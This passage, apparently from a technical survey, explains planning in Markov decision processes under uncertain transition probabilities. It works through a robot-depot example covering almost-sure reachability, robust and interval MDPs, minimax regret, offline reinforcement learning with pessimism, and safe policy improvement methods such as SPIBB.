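Later results were more modest. For the same randomized consensus protocol and goal, Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced 400 state-action pairs to 76, whereas Engelen and colleagues reduced them to 232. Engelen's team could not make a proper comparison because the 2017 team had used modified models and had misplaced the data and code. In Engelen's benchmarks, the new rules removed between about 15 and 70 per cent of what the older reductions had left, depending on the model. The computation usually took minutes at most,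 so it is worth trying before any demanding exploration, but these results give little reason to expect a reduction of 94 per cent.

### Why discounted reward needs the probabilities

The graph can show that a robot will arrive, but discounted reward also depends on when it arrives. With y = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the door takes 100 pushes on average, so the long route is worth only 0.16. At x = 0.12, the short route wrecks about one robot in eight but is still worth 0.88.

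A discount factor very close to 1 does not remove this conflict. With γ = 0.999 and y = 0.5, the long route is worth 0.998, so "short" still has the higher discounted value whenever x is below 0.002. For every γ below 1, there are values of x and y for which the route that can fail has a higher discounted value than the route that succeeds with probability 1. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a more general proof by Alur and colleagues that no translation of reachability into discounted reward preserves even near-optimality.

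A designer therefore has to decide which of the two goals the task has. Almost-sure reachability suits tasks in which failure is irreparable and delay matters little. If delay matters a lot, the designer needs at least a lower bound on y. For example, if y is at least 0.2, the long route has a value of at least 0.792 at γ = 0.95.

### Errors in the list of outcomes

A single missing outcome can make the result wrong. Suppose the owner of the dangerous depot doesn't realise that a push can wreck the robot, and so leaves this outcome off the list. The algorithm then gives the long route a success probability of 1, and nothing in the computation reveals the mistake. If y = 0.1 and z = 0.02, the long route actually succeeds 83 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the short route.

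The omission becomes apparent when the system makes a transition that is not on the list. One such transition proves the list wrong, without any statistics. The owner should therefore log every transition, have software compare it with the list, and stop the system at the first mismatch. The owner can then add the missing outcome and run the algorithm again. But the first mismatch may be the accident itself. In this example, one trip in six ends in a wreck, so the owner would probably lose a robot within the first few trips.

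If no mismatch occurs, the owner can conclude only that any missing outcome is rare. After n pushes without a mismatch, the probability of a missing outcome is below about 3/n per push, with 95 per cent confidence. After 300 such pushes, this upper bound is about 1 per cent.

A listed outcome that never happens can also mislead the algorithm. If the outcome is harmful, the algorithm becomes too cautious and may remove a good action. If it is helpful, the algorithm may give the robot a task it can't complete. For example, if someone has welded the door shut, y is 0 and the robot keeps pushing forever. It never makes an unlisted transition, so the only sign of trouble is a growing count of failed pushes.

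When in doubt, a designer should include harmful outcomes and leave out helpful ones. But if the list includes every conceivable accident, every action may lead to a wreck, so the algorithm removes all the actions and finds no policy. In a physical system, outcomes treated as impossible usually have some small probability, so the designer has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore. An agent that is free to explore can instead assume the best listed outcome until experience contradicts it.

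### Learning the possible outcomes from trials

Someone without a reliable list can try to learn the possible outcomes by observation. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n trials is (1−p)^n. For this to be at most δ, the number of trials must satisfy

n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1−p)

With p = 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, this is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, or 59 trials.

| Probability of the outcome | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
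|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Seeing an outcome once therefore takes far fewer trials than the 738 needed to measure its probability to within 0.05. But the formula requires a lower limit on p, and observations alone can't establish one, because there could always be a rarer outcome that hasn't occurred yet.

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, proved that this obstacle is fundamental. They consider how to certify, from samples alone, that a given policy reaches its goal with probability 1. Their certificate is a function, called a ranking supermartingale, that gives each state a non-negative number. Outside the goal, this number must fall by at least some fixed amount per step on average. Since it can't fall below zero, the agent can't stay away from the goal for ever.

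For the original depot with y = 0.5, the expected number of steps to the goal is a certificate for the long route. It is 3 at D, 2 at C and 0 at G. Moving from D to C lowers it from 3 to 2. From C, the robot reaches G or stays at C with equal probability, so the average falls from 2 to 1. The definition also requires a decrease in every other state outside the goal, which is impossible in X. The owner must therefore first remove X and the state that follows G from the model, which is valid because the long route can't reach X.

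The impossibility proof uses a system like the depot's door. One state leads to the goal with a tiny probability and otherwise back to itself. Until someone observes the move to the goal, the data look the same as data from a system in which the goal is unreachable. The number of samples needed grows without limit as the probability shrinks, so no number that depends only on the size of the problem and the required confidence is enough. Akshay and colleagues show that the same obstacle prevents anyone from checking a proposed certificate. The depot's owner avoids the problem because they know from the start that a push can open the door.

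The obstacle disappears if one knows a number p_min such that every possible outcome has at least that probability. Suppose that p_min is 0.05 and that the depot's owner wants to check the long route. The two actions on this route, "long" and "push", could each lead to any of the five states, which makes ten outcomes to check for. If the owner divides the permitted 5 per cent error equally among them, each action needs ln(200)/0.0513, or 104, trials. The owner can then be 95 per cent confident of having seen everything that can happen on the long route, and can apply the graph algorithm without having a robot try the short route.

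Akshay and colleagues use p_min to learn a certificate instead. They estimate the transition probabilities, calculate the expected number of steps to the goal in the estimated model, and prove that the result is a valid certificate for the real system if the estimates are accurate enough. They assume that the policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. The number of samples in their guarantee is polynomial in D/(p_min/2)^D and other quantities, where D is the greatest distance of any state from the goal. With p_min = 0.05, this expression is 3,200 for D = 2 and about 10^17 for D = 10. It is still an open question whether such rapid growth is unavoidable.

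The accuracy condition is often stricter than necessary. At the depot, an owner who estimates y as 0.1 when it is really 0.5 obtains the values 11 at D and 10 at C. The theorem's condition fails, but the certificate is still valid because the value at C falls by 5 per step on average. Any positive estimate of y gives a valid certificate here. Akshay and colleagues tested seven problems, and the condition failed in three, but the certificate was valid in all seven. They made the models differ by altering the probabilities directly, so the tests do not show how many samples a real system would need.

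Justifying a value for p_min is harder. For a computer protocol that picks one of 16 options at random, the value follows from the design. For a machine, assuming p_min = 0.05 means assuming that every accident is either impossible or has at least a 1 in 20 chance of happening on each attempt. An engineer may reasonably believe that a working door opens at least that often, but has no such reason to rule out rarer accidents. To account for those, the engineer still needs a list of outcomes based on an understanding of the machine.

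Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need to be given p_min. It works in stages, guessing 1/2 in the first and halving the guess in each later one. It also tightens the required accuracy and confidence at every stage. If the true p_min is 0.05, the guess is low enough from the fifth stage onwards. With probability 1, the algorithm returns a non-optimal policy in only finitely many stages, but its output doesn't show when the last of these has passed. In nine standard benchmarks, the policy's success rate took a median of two stages to settle. In one of them, the calculated bounds on the best success rate began to converge only around stage 16, so a user would have had a good policy long before there was evidence that it was good. Because the method has no fixed stopping point, it is better suited to a simulator than to a machine that trials can damage.

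In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) give a similar guarantee for an algorithm that does not estimate transition probabilities. It keeps one estimated success rate for each state-action pair and adjusts it after every observed transition. For 1,000 states and ten actions, this takes 10,000 numbers, compared with up to 10 million for a full model. They report that the algorithm needs far fewer samples than the earlier method on standard benchmarks. Their proof assumes that there are no end components outside the final states. Merging end components beforehand satisfies this assumption, but finding them requires knowing the graph, so the method is most useful to someone who already knows the possible outcomes and has a simulator to supply samples.

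## Planning from ranges of probabilities

Unlike a list of possible outcomes, ranges of probabilities limit how bad a wrong choice can be. An engineer who can't say exactly how often the depot's door opens may still be confident that y is between 0.4 and 0.6. With such a range for every unknown probability, one can compute how badly each policy could turn out and choose the one with the best worst case. Sometimes one can also prove that no trial would change the choice.

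Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, defined a bounded-parameter MDP as the set of all ordinary MDPs that share the same states and actions and whose transition probabilities and rewards lie between given lower and upper limits. Many later authors call this an interval MDP. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) justified planning from ranges on the grounds that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and estimates of these are often far from accurate in practice.

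### The robust Bellman equation

In an interval MDP, a policy has a range of values instead of a single value. For example, the long route is worth 0.884 if y = 0.4 and 0.919 if y = 0.6. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), the journal version of Givan, Leach and Dean's work, gives an algorithm that computes the tightest such range for any policy. A robust policy maximizes the lower end of its range.

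Researchers often describe the worst case as a game. The designer chooses a policy, then an imaginary opponent called nature chooses the least favourable probabilities that the ranges allow. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the best guaranteed value satisfies a Bellman equation with an extra minimum:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s,a) of Σ p(s′) · ( r(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′) ) ]

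Here P(s,a) is the set of distributions over next states that the ranges allow for action a in state s. The reward is inside the sum because it may depend on the next state, as it does at the depot. Robust value iteration uses this right-hand side for its updates and converges at least as fast as ordinary value iteration.

For interval MDPs, sorting is enough to find the inner minimum:

1. Work out what each possible next state is worth, as the reward for entering it plus its discounted value under the current guess.
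2. Give every next state its lower limit of probability.
3. Sort the next states from worst to best.
4. Distribute the remaining probability in that order, raising each state to its upper limit before moving on to the next, until the total is 1.

No allowed distribution has a lower average. Any other distribution puts too little probability on some bad state and too much on a better one, and moving the difference to the bad state lowers its average.

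The dangerous depot, where a push can also wreck the robot, shows the procedure at work:

| Result of a push | Range | Worth | Lower limit | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wreck | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| robot stays in C | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.796 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| robot reaches G | 0.40 to 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The lower limits add up to 0.71, which leaves 0.29 to distribute. The first 0.04 goes to the wreck, which brings it to its upper limit. The other 0.25 goes to staying in C, and nothing remains for G. The corridor is then worth 0.40/(1 − 0.95·0.55), or 0.838, so staying there is worth 0.95 times that, or 0.796. Sorting from best to worst instead gives the most favourable probabilities, under which the corridor is worth 0.953.

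Computing the extra minimum takes some time. Iyengar timed robust value iteration on random problems with 500 states and ten actions, using sets based on statistical distance instead of intervals. It needed about as many sweeps as ordinary value iteration and a little under twice the time. With 2,000 states it took nearly five times as long, 650 seconds compared with 136.

In *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended interval value iteration, which plans from ranges of probabilities, to undiscounted problems where the agent only has to reach a target. They proved that the number of sweeps is polynomial once end components have been merged.

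### When the ranges settle the choice

In the original depot, where a push can't wreck the robot, if y is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x is between 0.12 and 0.30, then "long" is worth between 0.884 and 0.919, and "short" between 0.70 and 0.88. The lowest value for "long" is higher than the highest value for "short", so "long" is the better route for every combination of x and y in these ranges, and the owner doesn't need to run a trial.

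The same test works in larger problems. Robust value iteration gives a lower limit on the optimal value of each state. As Iyengar points out, replacing the inner minimum with a maximum gives an upper limit. Putting these limits into the Bellman equation gives each action in each state a lower and an upper value. If one action's lower value is at least as high as the upper values of all the others, that action is optimal in every MDP the ranges allow. If this holds in every state that the resulting policy can reach, the ranges are enough to choose an optimal policy.

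Now let x lie between 0.05 and 0.30. "Short" is then worth between 0.70 and 0.95, which overlaps with the range for "long", so the ranges don't show which is better. The robust choice is still "long", because its worst-case value is 0.884, compared with 0.70 for "short". Choosing "long" loses at most 0.95 − 0.884 = 0.066, which happens if x = 0.05 and y = 0.4. An owner who accepts a loss of 0.07 can therefore choose "long" without exploring.

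In a larger problem, the difference between the upper and lower limits at the starting state bounds this loss, but the bound can be loose. For x between 0.12 and 0.30, it is 0.919 − 0.884 = 0.036, although the real loss is zero. Both limits are values of the long route, the upper with a good door and the lower with a bad one.

The test for overlap can also fail when two options depend on the same unknown. A detour that reaches the corridor one step later is worth exactly 0.95 times as much as "long", whatever y is. But if y can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the value of "long" ranges from 0.792 to 0.938 and the value of the detour from 0.752 to 0.891, so the ranges overlap. The designer has to compare such options within the same model, using the same value of y for both.

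When the ranges don't settle the choice, the owner can still use them to work out which trials would help. Suppose that x is between 0.05 and 0.30 and the owner wants to lose at most 0.05. The owner then only needs to show that y is at least 0.474, because that makes "long" worth at least 0.90. If the door really opens half the time, about 1,000 pushes would normally establish this with 95 per cent confidence, without endangering a robot. To settle the choice by studying the short route instead, with y still between 0.4 and 0.6, the owner would have to show that x is above 0.116. Since the true x is 0.12, this would take about 20,000 trips and 2,500 wrecks.

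### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation lets nature choose separately for each state and action. Such a set of models is called (s,a)-rectangular because it contains every combination of the separate choices, just as a rectangle contains every combination of its x and y coordinates. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that every interval MDP has this form. In the weaker s-rectangular form, nature chooses separately for each state, but the probabilities of different actions in the same state may be linked.

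Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because it turns nature's task into an MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) constructs this MDP for a fixed policy, with the same states, the allowed distributions in each state as nature's "actions", and rewards of the opposite sign. Nature's choice in one state never restricts its choices in another, so value iteration can minimise each state's value independently, and a single model is the worst for all starting states.

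With (s,a)-rectangular ranges, a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is enough. With s-rectangular sets, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and two actions in which the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

If the long route had two doors of the same make, they would share the same unknown y. Once the designer uses this fact, the set is no longer rectangular, because choosing y for one door also fixes it for the other. This case is easy because only one number varies, but in general linked probabilities cause several difficulties.

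Even finding the worst case of a single given policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Goh and colleagues, uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a graph exactly once. The agent has no choices and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is at the starting point. The probabilities of moving along the arrows can vary, but the probabilities of arriving at each point, like those of leaving it, must add up to 1, which links the states. The worst case keeps the agent away from the start for as long as possible. The return can fall to 1/(1−γ^n), where n is the number of points, only if a complete round trip exists. A fast way to compute the worst case would therefore also solve the round-trip problem quickly, which is possible only if P = NP.

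Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that the best policy may also need memory. In an example that Grand-Clément uses, one of two actions leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state that gives no reward, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Either way, it then returns to the start. The best policy without memory chooses at random every time, which guarantees an expected discounted reward of 4.87 when γ = 0.95. A policy that uses the first result to make every later choice guarantees 9.27.

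Finally, the best policy may depend on how likely the agent is to start in each state.

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are the only ones that dynamic programming methods, such as value iteration, can handle in full generality. When probabilities are linked, a designer therefore has to widen the set until it is rectangular, find special structure or accept an approximation.

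### Are robust policies too cautious?

Widening a set until it is rectangular allows combinations that can't occur. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3, whatever the proportion. But a rectangular model allows one proportion for the announcement and another for the final colour. If the proportion is completely unknown, the chance of red in this model can be anything from 1/9 to 1.

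*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) gives a more practical example. Wind may push a drone into an obstacle on its left or on its right, but is unlikely to do both. Suppose that a flight has two legs, and that a west wind causes a crash on the first leg with probability 0.2, while an east wind causes one on the second leg with the same probability. If the wind stays the same throughout, the drone arrives 80 per cent of the time in either wind. Separate ranges for the two legs allow a 0.2 crash risk on both, so the worst case becomes 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. A designer using those ranges would choose a route that succeeds only 70 per cent of the time over this one.

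Rectangularity also lets nature change the probabilities between visits to the same state. Iyengar proved that this does not alter the worst-case value of a policy that depends only on the current state. However, the designer loses the chance to learn from early results, which nearly doubled the guarantee in the example with two actions.

Iyengar also compared robust policies with ordinary ones on three randomly generated problems about when to stop a process. He estimated the probabilities from simulated data and computed robust policies for various confidence levels. At 95 per cent confidence, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary one if the estimates were exactly right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. He calls these experiments preliminary, and they don't show how often anything close to the worst case occurs.

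One reply to the charge of excessive caution is to change the objective. The regret of a policy in a given model is the difference between the best possible value in that model and the policy's own value. A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret as small as possible. Let x lie between 0.05 and 0.13, and y between 0.4 and 0.6:

| Route | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| short | 0.870 | 0.049 |
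| long | 0.884 | 0.066 |

The robust choice is "long", but the minimax-regret choice is "short". Choosing "long" for a random 43 per cent of jobs reduces the largest expected regret to 0.028. An owner who has promised a minimum delivery rate needs the robust policy, whereas minimax regret is suitable for an owner who mainly wants to avoid missing a much better option.

Regret is harder to compute in larger problems because the best policy differs from model to model. Lecture slides from PRISM, a software project for checking probabilistic models, recommend regret as a compromise between robustness and caution. The slides replace ordinary rectangularity with a version that accounts for dependencies over n steps.

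Another reply is to keep the links between probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* assumes that every transition probability is a linear function of underlying factors, and treats those factors as the source of uncertainty. In the drone example, wind direction would be one such factor. This lets transitions in different states vary together, but the method applies only when the designer can describe the uncertainty in this form.

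Rickard and colleagues instead sample models from an uncertain parametric MDP, whose transition probabilities depend on parameters, such as the wind, drawn from a possibly unknown distribution. They draw N sets of parameters and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across the N resulting MDPs. Each sampled MDP is complete, so it preserves the links. The scenario approach, from optimisation theory, then gives an upper bound on the probability that the policy will do worse in a newly drawn MDP than in any of the sampled ones.

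If a designer fixes a policy first and then tests it on 300 freshly drawn models without a failure, the 3/n rule for missing outcomes gives 95 per cent confidence that the policy fails in no more than about 1 per cent of such models. A policy computed from the same 300 models needs a higher bound on its failure rate, because it may be overfitted to them. Rickard and colleagues avoid policies with unlimited memory for this reason. Both guarantees hold only if the real system comes from the same distribution as the samples. If the designer invented the distribution of winds, the test gives no guarantee for the winds at the site.

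Even with sampling, the computation is hard, because the best random mixture of deterministic policies is the solution of a game with one row for each policy. With 20 states and four actions there are about a trillion rows, so Rickard and colleagues instead improve a single randomised policy in small steps. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle and colleagues, 2021) studies a related problem, in which the designer has a known list of models and maximises either the average or the worst value across the list. In their experiments, the new algorithm did significantly better than earlier exact methods, which could solve only small cases.

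If designers are willing to say how likely each model is, they do not need to plan for the worst case. Budd (2025), in *Situated Decision-Making in Uncertain Environments*, calls methods "resilient" if they aim for the best average over such beliefs, and "adaptive" if they change their behaviour as data arrive. In the regret example, an owner who considers all values in both ranges equally likely expects 0.910 from "short" and 0.904 from "long", and so chooses "short".

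The PRISM slides show how an adaptive method updates its beliefs. A vehicle considers five models equally likely, with either no current or a current from one of four directions. It tries to move north. If it stays where it is, it knows the current after that one move, because only one of the models could have produced that result. If it moves as intended, its belief in each of two models rises from 20 to about 23 per cent, and its belief in each of the others falls to about 18 per cent. The vehicle learns while doing its job, but its plan must depend on everything it has observed. The number of possible histories grows without limit, so designers usually have to approximate the best plan.

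### Where ranges come from

Many ranges are estimated from records. For each action, Iyengar includes every distribution whose statistical distance from the observed outcome frequencies, measured by relative entropy, is below a threshold set by the number of observations and the desired confidence. If 12 of 100 recorded trips by the short route ended in a wreck, his formula puts x between about 0.06 and 0.19 at 95 per cent confidence. With y between 0.4 and 0.6, "long" remains the robust choice, and its largest possible loss falls from 0.066 to 0.055.

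Grand-Clément points out that if the set of models allowed by the ranges contains the true model with probability 0.95, the robust policy achieves at least its computed worst-case value with probability 0.95 or more. The 0.95 must be the probability that all the ranges are correct at once, not that each one is correct separately.

Iyengar advises against simple boxes around the estimates because he sees no statistical basis for choosing their size. His objection is convincing when someone picks a width by hand, but weaker when each limit comes from a valid confidence interval. Even then, the resulting box may be larger than necessary.

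Ranges can also come from a physical calculation, an engineer's judgement or a known limit on a simulator's error. Givan and colleagues suggest merging similar states as another source. An owner with ten depots could treat all their doors as one state, with a range that covers the stiffest and the loosest. More data would never narrow this range, because the doors differ. The owner would have to model them separately to narrow it.

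If the range for y starts at 0, the door stays shut for ever in the worst case, and the long route's worst-case value is 0. The overview *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (2024) therefore defines interval MDPs so that every possible outcome has a lower limit above zero, so a designer must decide which outcomes are possible before setting any ranges.

### How a wrong range shows

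Some errors in the ranges are visible before the system runs. For each action, the lower limits must add up to no more than 1 and the upper limits to at least 1. Otherwise no probabilities fit the ranges, and at least one limit is wrong.

A single unlisted transition exposes an error in the list of outcomes, but other errors take more data to detect. Suppose the owner believes y is at least 0.4, but it is really 0.3. After about 65 pushes, the door will typically have opened 19 or 20 times, instead of the 26 or more that the owner expected. If y were 0.4, a shortfall this large would have only about a 5 per cent chance of occurring. If y were really 0.38, it would take more than 1,600 pushes to produce equally strong evidence. An owner who checks after every push needs a stricter threshold, because each check is another opportunity for a false alarm.

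These checks work only for actions the robot takes. Suppose the owner believes x is between 0.12 and 0.30, when it is really 0.03. The robot always takes the long route and, with y = 0.5, loses 0.97 − 0.905 = 0.065 per job. It never tries the short route, so it collects no data that could correct the range. If the range for x is instead too low and makes the short route look safe, the robot takes that route and the wrecks soon reveal the mistake. A designer should therefore look hardest for independent evidence, such as old records or results from similar machines, about the actions the robust policy avoids.

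## Learning from existing records without new trials

Operators of long-running systems often have records of what they did and what followed. Offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, computes a policy from these records without taking further actions in the real system. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe its appeal for medicine, education and recommendation services, where nobody can accurately simulate the patients, students and customers, and trying out decisions on them can do harm.

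The simplest method counts how often each action led to each outcome in each state, uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and plans with the resulting model. This works well if the log contains many records of every action in every state. Most logs don't, because the people or programs that produced them favoured some actions over others. How much one can learn depends on how their choices compare with those of a good policy.

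### Coverage

A log covers a policy if it contains enough of the states and actions that the policy would visit. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the single-policy concentrability coefficient:

C\* = max over s and a of d\*(s,a) / d^b(s,a)

Here d\*(s,a) is the discounted share of time that an optimal policy spends taking action a in state s, and d^b(s,a) is the share of that state-action pair in the log. The coefficient is 1 if the log has the same shares as the optimal policy, as an expert's records would, and it grows as the log underrepresents a state-action pair that the optimal policy uses.

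At the depot, with y = 0.5 and x = 0.12, the best policy always takes the long route. C\* is 20 if the operators took that route for one job in 20, and infinite if they never took it. If they always took it, C\* is 1, although the log then contains no data on the short route.

Older guarantees required the log to cover every candidate policy, which is often impossible. Jiang and Xie give the example of a branching tree in which every path is a separate policy. With two actions and 20 levels, the tree has more than a million paths, so at least one of them makes up less than a millionth of any log.

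### Why plain value learning overrates rare actions

Suppose that the depot's owner knows that y = 0.5, so "long" is worth 0.905, and estimates x from the log. A plain learner chooses "short" whenever the observed share of wrecks is below 0.095. The true share is 0.12, so this choice is always a mistake, and it is a common one when the log is short:

| Records of "short" | Chance that the plain learner chooses "short" |
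|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 30 | 28% |

More actions make the problem worse. Suppose the depot had ten routes like "short", each with x = 0.12 and five records. The chance that at least one route has a clean record is 99.9 per cent. The learner would almost certainly pick such a route and value it at 1, when it is worth 0.88. Choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates favours those that are too high by luck.

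In problems with many steps, the error spreads to other states. The Bellman equation sets a state's value to that of the action with the highest estimate, so one overrated action raises the estimate for its own state and for every state that leads there. An agent that explores would soon try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline learner has no chance to do so before its policy is used.

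### Pessimism

The remedy is to judge each action by the lowest value that the records reasonably allow. If "short" has n clean records, the 95 per cent upper limit on x is the value at which n successes in a row would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1−x)^n = 0.05

For n = 20 this gives x = 0.139, so the pessimistic value of "short" is 0.861, below 0.905, and the owner should choose "long". With 30 clean records the limit falls to 0.095, which raises the pessimistic value of "short" to just above the value of "long", so the owner should choose "short". If the log contains one wreck, the owner needs 48 records before choosing "short". Since x is really 0.12, the chance of getting 30 clean records and so choosing wrongly is only about 2 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the plain learner with a log of that size.

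Jiang and Xie explain why this works using a choice among several actions. The learner picks the action with the highest lower limit on its value. If every lower limit is correct, that action's true value is at least the lower limit of the best action. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best action's true value and its lower limit, however uncertain the other actions are. If the best action has few records, the same argument applies to any well-recorded alternative, so the learner does nearly as well as the best action that the log covers properly.

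For problems with many steps, Li and colleagues use an algorithm called VI-LCB, which is value iteration with lower confidence bounds. It estimates the transition probabilities P̂ from the log and repeats the update

Q(s,a) = max{ r(s,a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · V(s′) − b(s,a), 0 }

where V(s′) is the highest Q-value in s′. The penalty b(s,a) shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records of a in s. It also depends on how much the values of the possible next states differ. An action whose outcomes are all worth about the same needs few records, because errors in their probabilities hardly change its value.

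Li and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is within ε of the best with high probability if the log contains on the order of

S · C\* / ((1−γ)³ε²)

independent transitions, apart from logarithmic factors. Compared with the rate for a generative model, C\* takes the place of the number of actions, since the log has to cover only what one optimal policy does.

They also prove a lower bound of the same order, using a slightly smaller version of the coefficient. For five states, a coefficient of 20, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, this lower bound is about 12,700 transitions. For every method, there is some problem where a log of that size leaves at least a 1/8 probability of missing the margin. The upper bound, whose constants they call conservative, would require more than 10^16 transitions. Like the general bounds on exploration, these formulas show how the need for data grows, but the depot's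 owner can't use them to work out how many records are enough.

Pessimism can also lead to a worse choice. If x were really 0.02, an owner with 20 clean records would still choose "long" and lose 0.075 per job. The robots would then collect no records that could correct the choice, as happens when a range overstates the risk.

### What happens without coverage

The guarantee of Li and colleagues takes C\* as given. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked how large a log must be if someone chooses the best possible logging policy in advance, without knowing the transition probabilities, and can't change it while the data come in. With runs of H steps, a learner needs on the order of at least

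A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

runs in the worst case. The number grows exponentially when both the number of states and the length of a run increase.

The combination lock with 20 positions shows why. If the logging policy chooses at random, only one 20-step run in 524,288 includes an action at the last position. C\*, which measures coverage, is about a million for this log. Favouring one action would help with some locks and make others harder. An agent that adjusts its choices as it learns can open the same lock in at most 230 steps.

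Xiao and colleagues prove that starting from a nearly optimal policy doesn't remove the exponential growth either. But the growth is less of an obstacle in small problems. With two actions and the depot's five states, the exponential factor is only 16, however long the runs are.

Xiao and colleagues also criticise the data sets used to test offline methods. Most of the promising results they examined came from logs produced by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they consider an unrealistic way to collect data. Such logs cover good behaviour well, which suits pessimistic algorithms, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a method will work on a log from mediocre operators.

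### Safe policy improvement

The owner of a system that already works may care more about not making it worse than about finding the best policy. Safe policy improvement accepts a new policy only if it can be established from the records, with probability at least 1−δ, that the policy's value is no more than a small margin ζ below that of the baseline, the policy that produced the records.

A natural test of a new policy compares its lowest plausible value with the baseline's highest. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, point out that this test is stricter than necessary because it may assume different transition probabilities for the two policies. With enough uncertainty, the baseline fails the test even when compared with itself.

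Suppose the depot's robots have been taking the detour that reaches the corridor one step later than "long", and that y could again be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Switching to "long" gains at least 0.040 for every value of y in that range. The natural test still rejects "long", because the lowest value of "long", 0.792, is less than the detour's highest, 0.891.

Petrik and colleagues therefore look for the policy π that maximises

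min over all plausible models of [ value of π − value of the baseline ]

with both values computed in the same model. They call this minimising robust baseline regret. Since keeping the baseline scores 0, the solution is never worse than the baseline in any plausible model. It can also improve some states and leave the others alone, whereas the usual test accepts or rejects a whole policy.

The best policy may have to choose actions at random. In one example from Petrik and colleagues, there are two models and two actions, and each action gains 1 over the baseline in a different model and nothing in the other. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of 0.5. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, even for (s,a)-rectangular sets of models. They propose an approximation that treats the outcome probabilities of the baseline's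 own actions as known exactly, reasoning that the log contains many records of those actions.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that this assumption removes all uncertainty if the baseline sometimes takes every action. Their own method, usually abbreviated to SPIBB, is simpler:

1. Count the records of each state-action pair and mark those with fewer than a chosen threshold as uncertain.
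2. Give each uncertain action the same probability as in the baseline.
3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions according to the estimated model.
4. Recalculate the values and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the operators chose between three routes at random, and 20 of 100 recorded jobs went by "short", 50 by the detour and 30 by "long". With a threshold of 25, only "short" is uncertain. The new policy keeps using it for 20 per cent of jobs and sends the other 80 per cent by "long". With y = 0.5 and x = 0.12, the value rises from 0.877 to 0.900. Using "long" for every job would give 0.905, but the method doesn't reduce the use of an uncertain action.

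A variant allows the new policy to use uncertain actions less often than the baseline, but never more often. If three of the 20 short trips had ended in wrecks, the new policy would never choose "short". Laroche and colleagues' proof of safety does not cover this variant, but it was even safer than the original in their experiments. They repeated the procedure 100,000 times in various simulated problems, with a new log each time, and examined the worst 1 per cent of runs as well as the average. Both versions did better than the earlier methods tested.

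The proof for the original method requires a very large threshold N. The permitted loss is

(4·Vmax/(1−γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2SA·2^S/δ) )

minus the improvement that the estimated model predicts, where Vmax is the largest possible value. For the original depot, with two actions, Vmax = 1 and δ = 0.05, a threshold of 200 permits a loss of nearly 25, although no policy there can lose more than 1. Reducing this term to 0.05 would take 48 million records of each pair. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, tested the provably safe algorithms and likewise found that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

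Scholl and colleagues also found an error in the safety proof for a later family of methods, Soft-SPIBB, which permits small changes even to poorly recorded actions. The proof assumed that uncertainty grows by less than a factor of 1/γ, on average, from one step to the next. But if an action leads to n states with equal probability, each receives about 1/n of the records, so its error bound is about √n times as large. For γ = 0.95, the factor must stay below about 1.05, but two next states already give 1.41. They repaired the method and proved the new version safe, but a variant without a proof performed best in their experiments.

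Baseline bootstrapping also needs the baseline's action probabilities, which may not have been recorded if people made the decisions. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mentions pharmaceutical tests and crop management as examples. When the probabilities are missing, one can estimate them from the log, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) gives safety bounds for this case.

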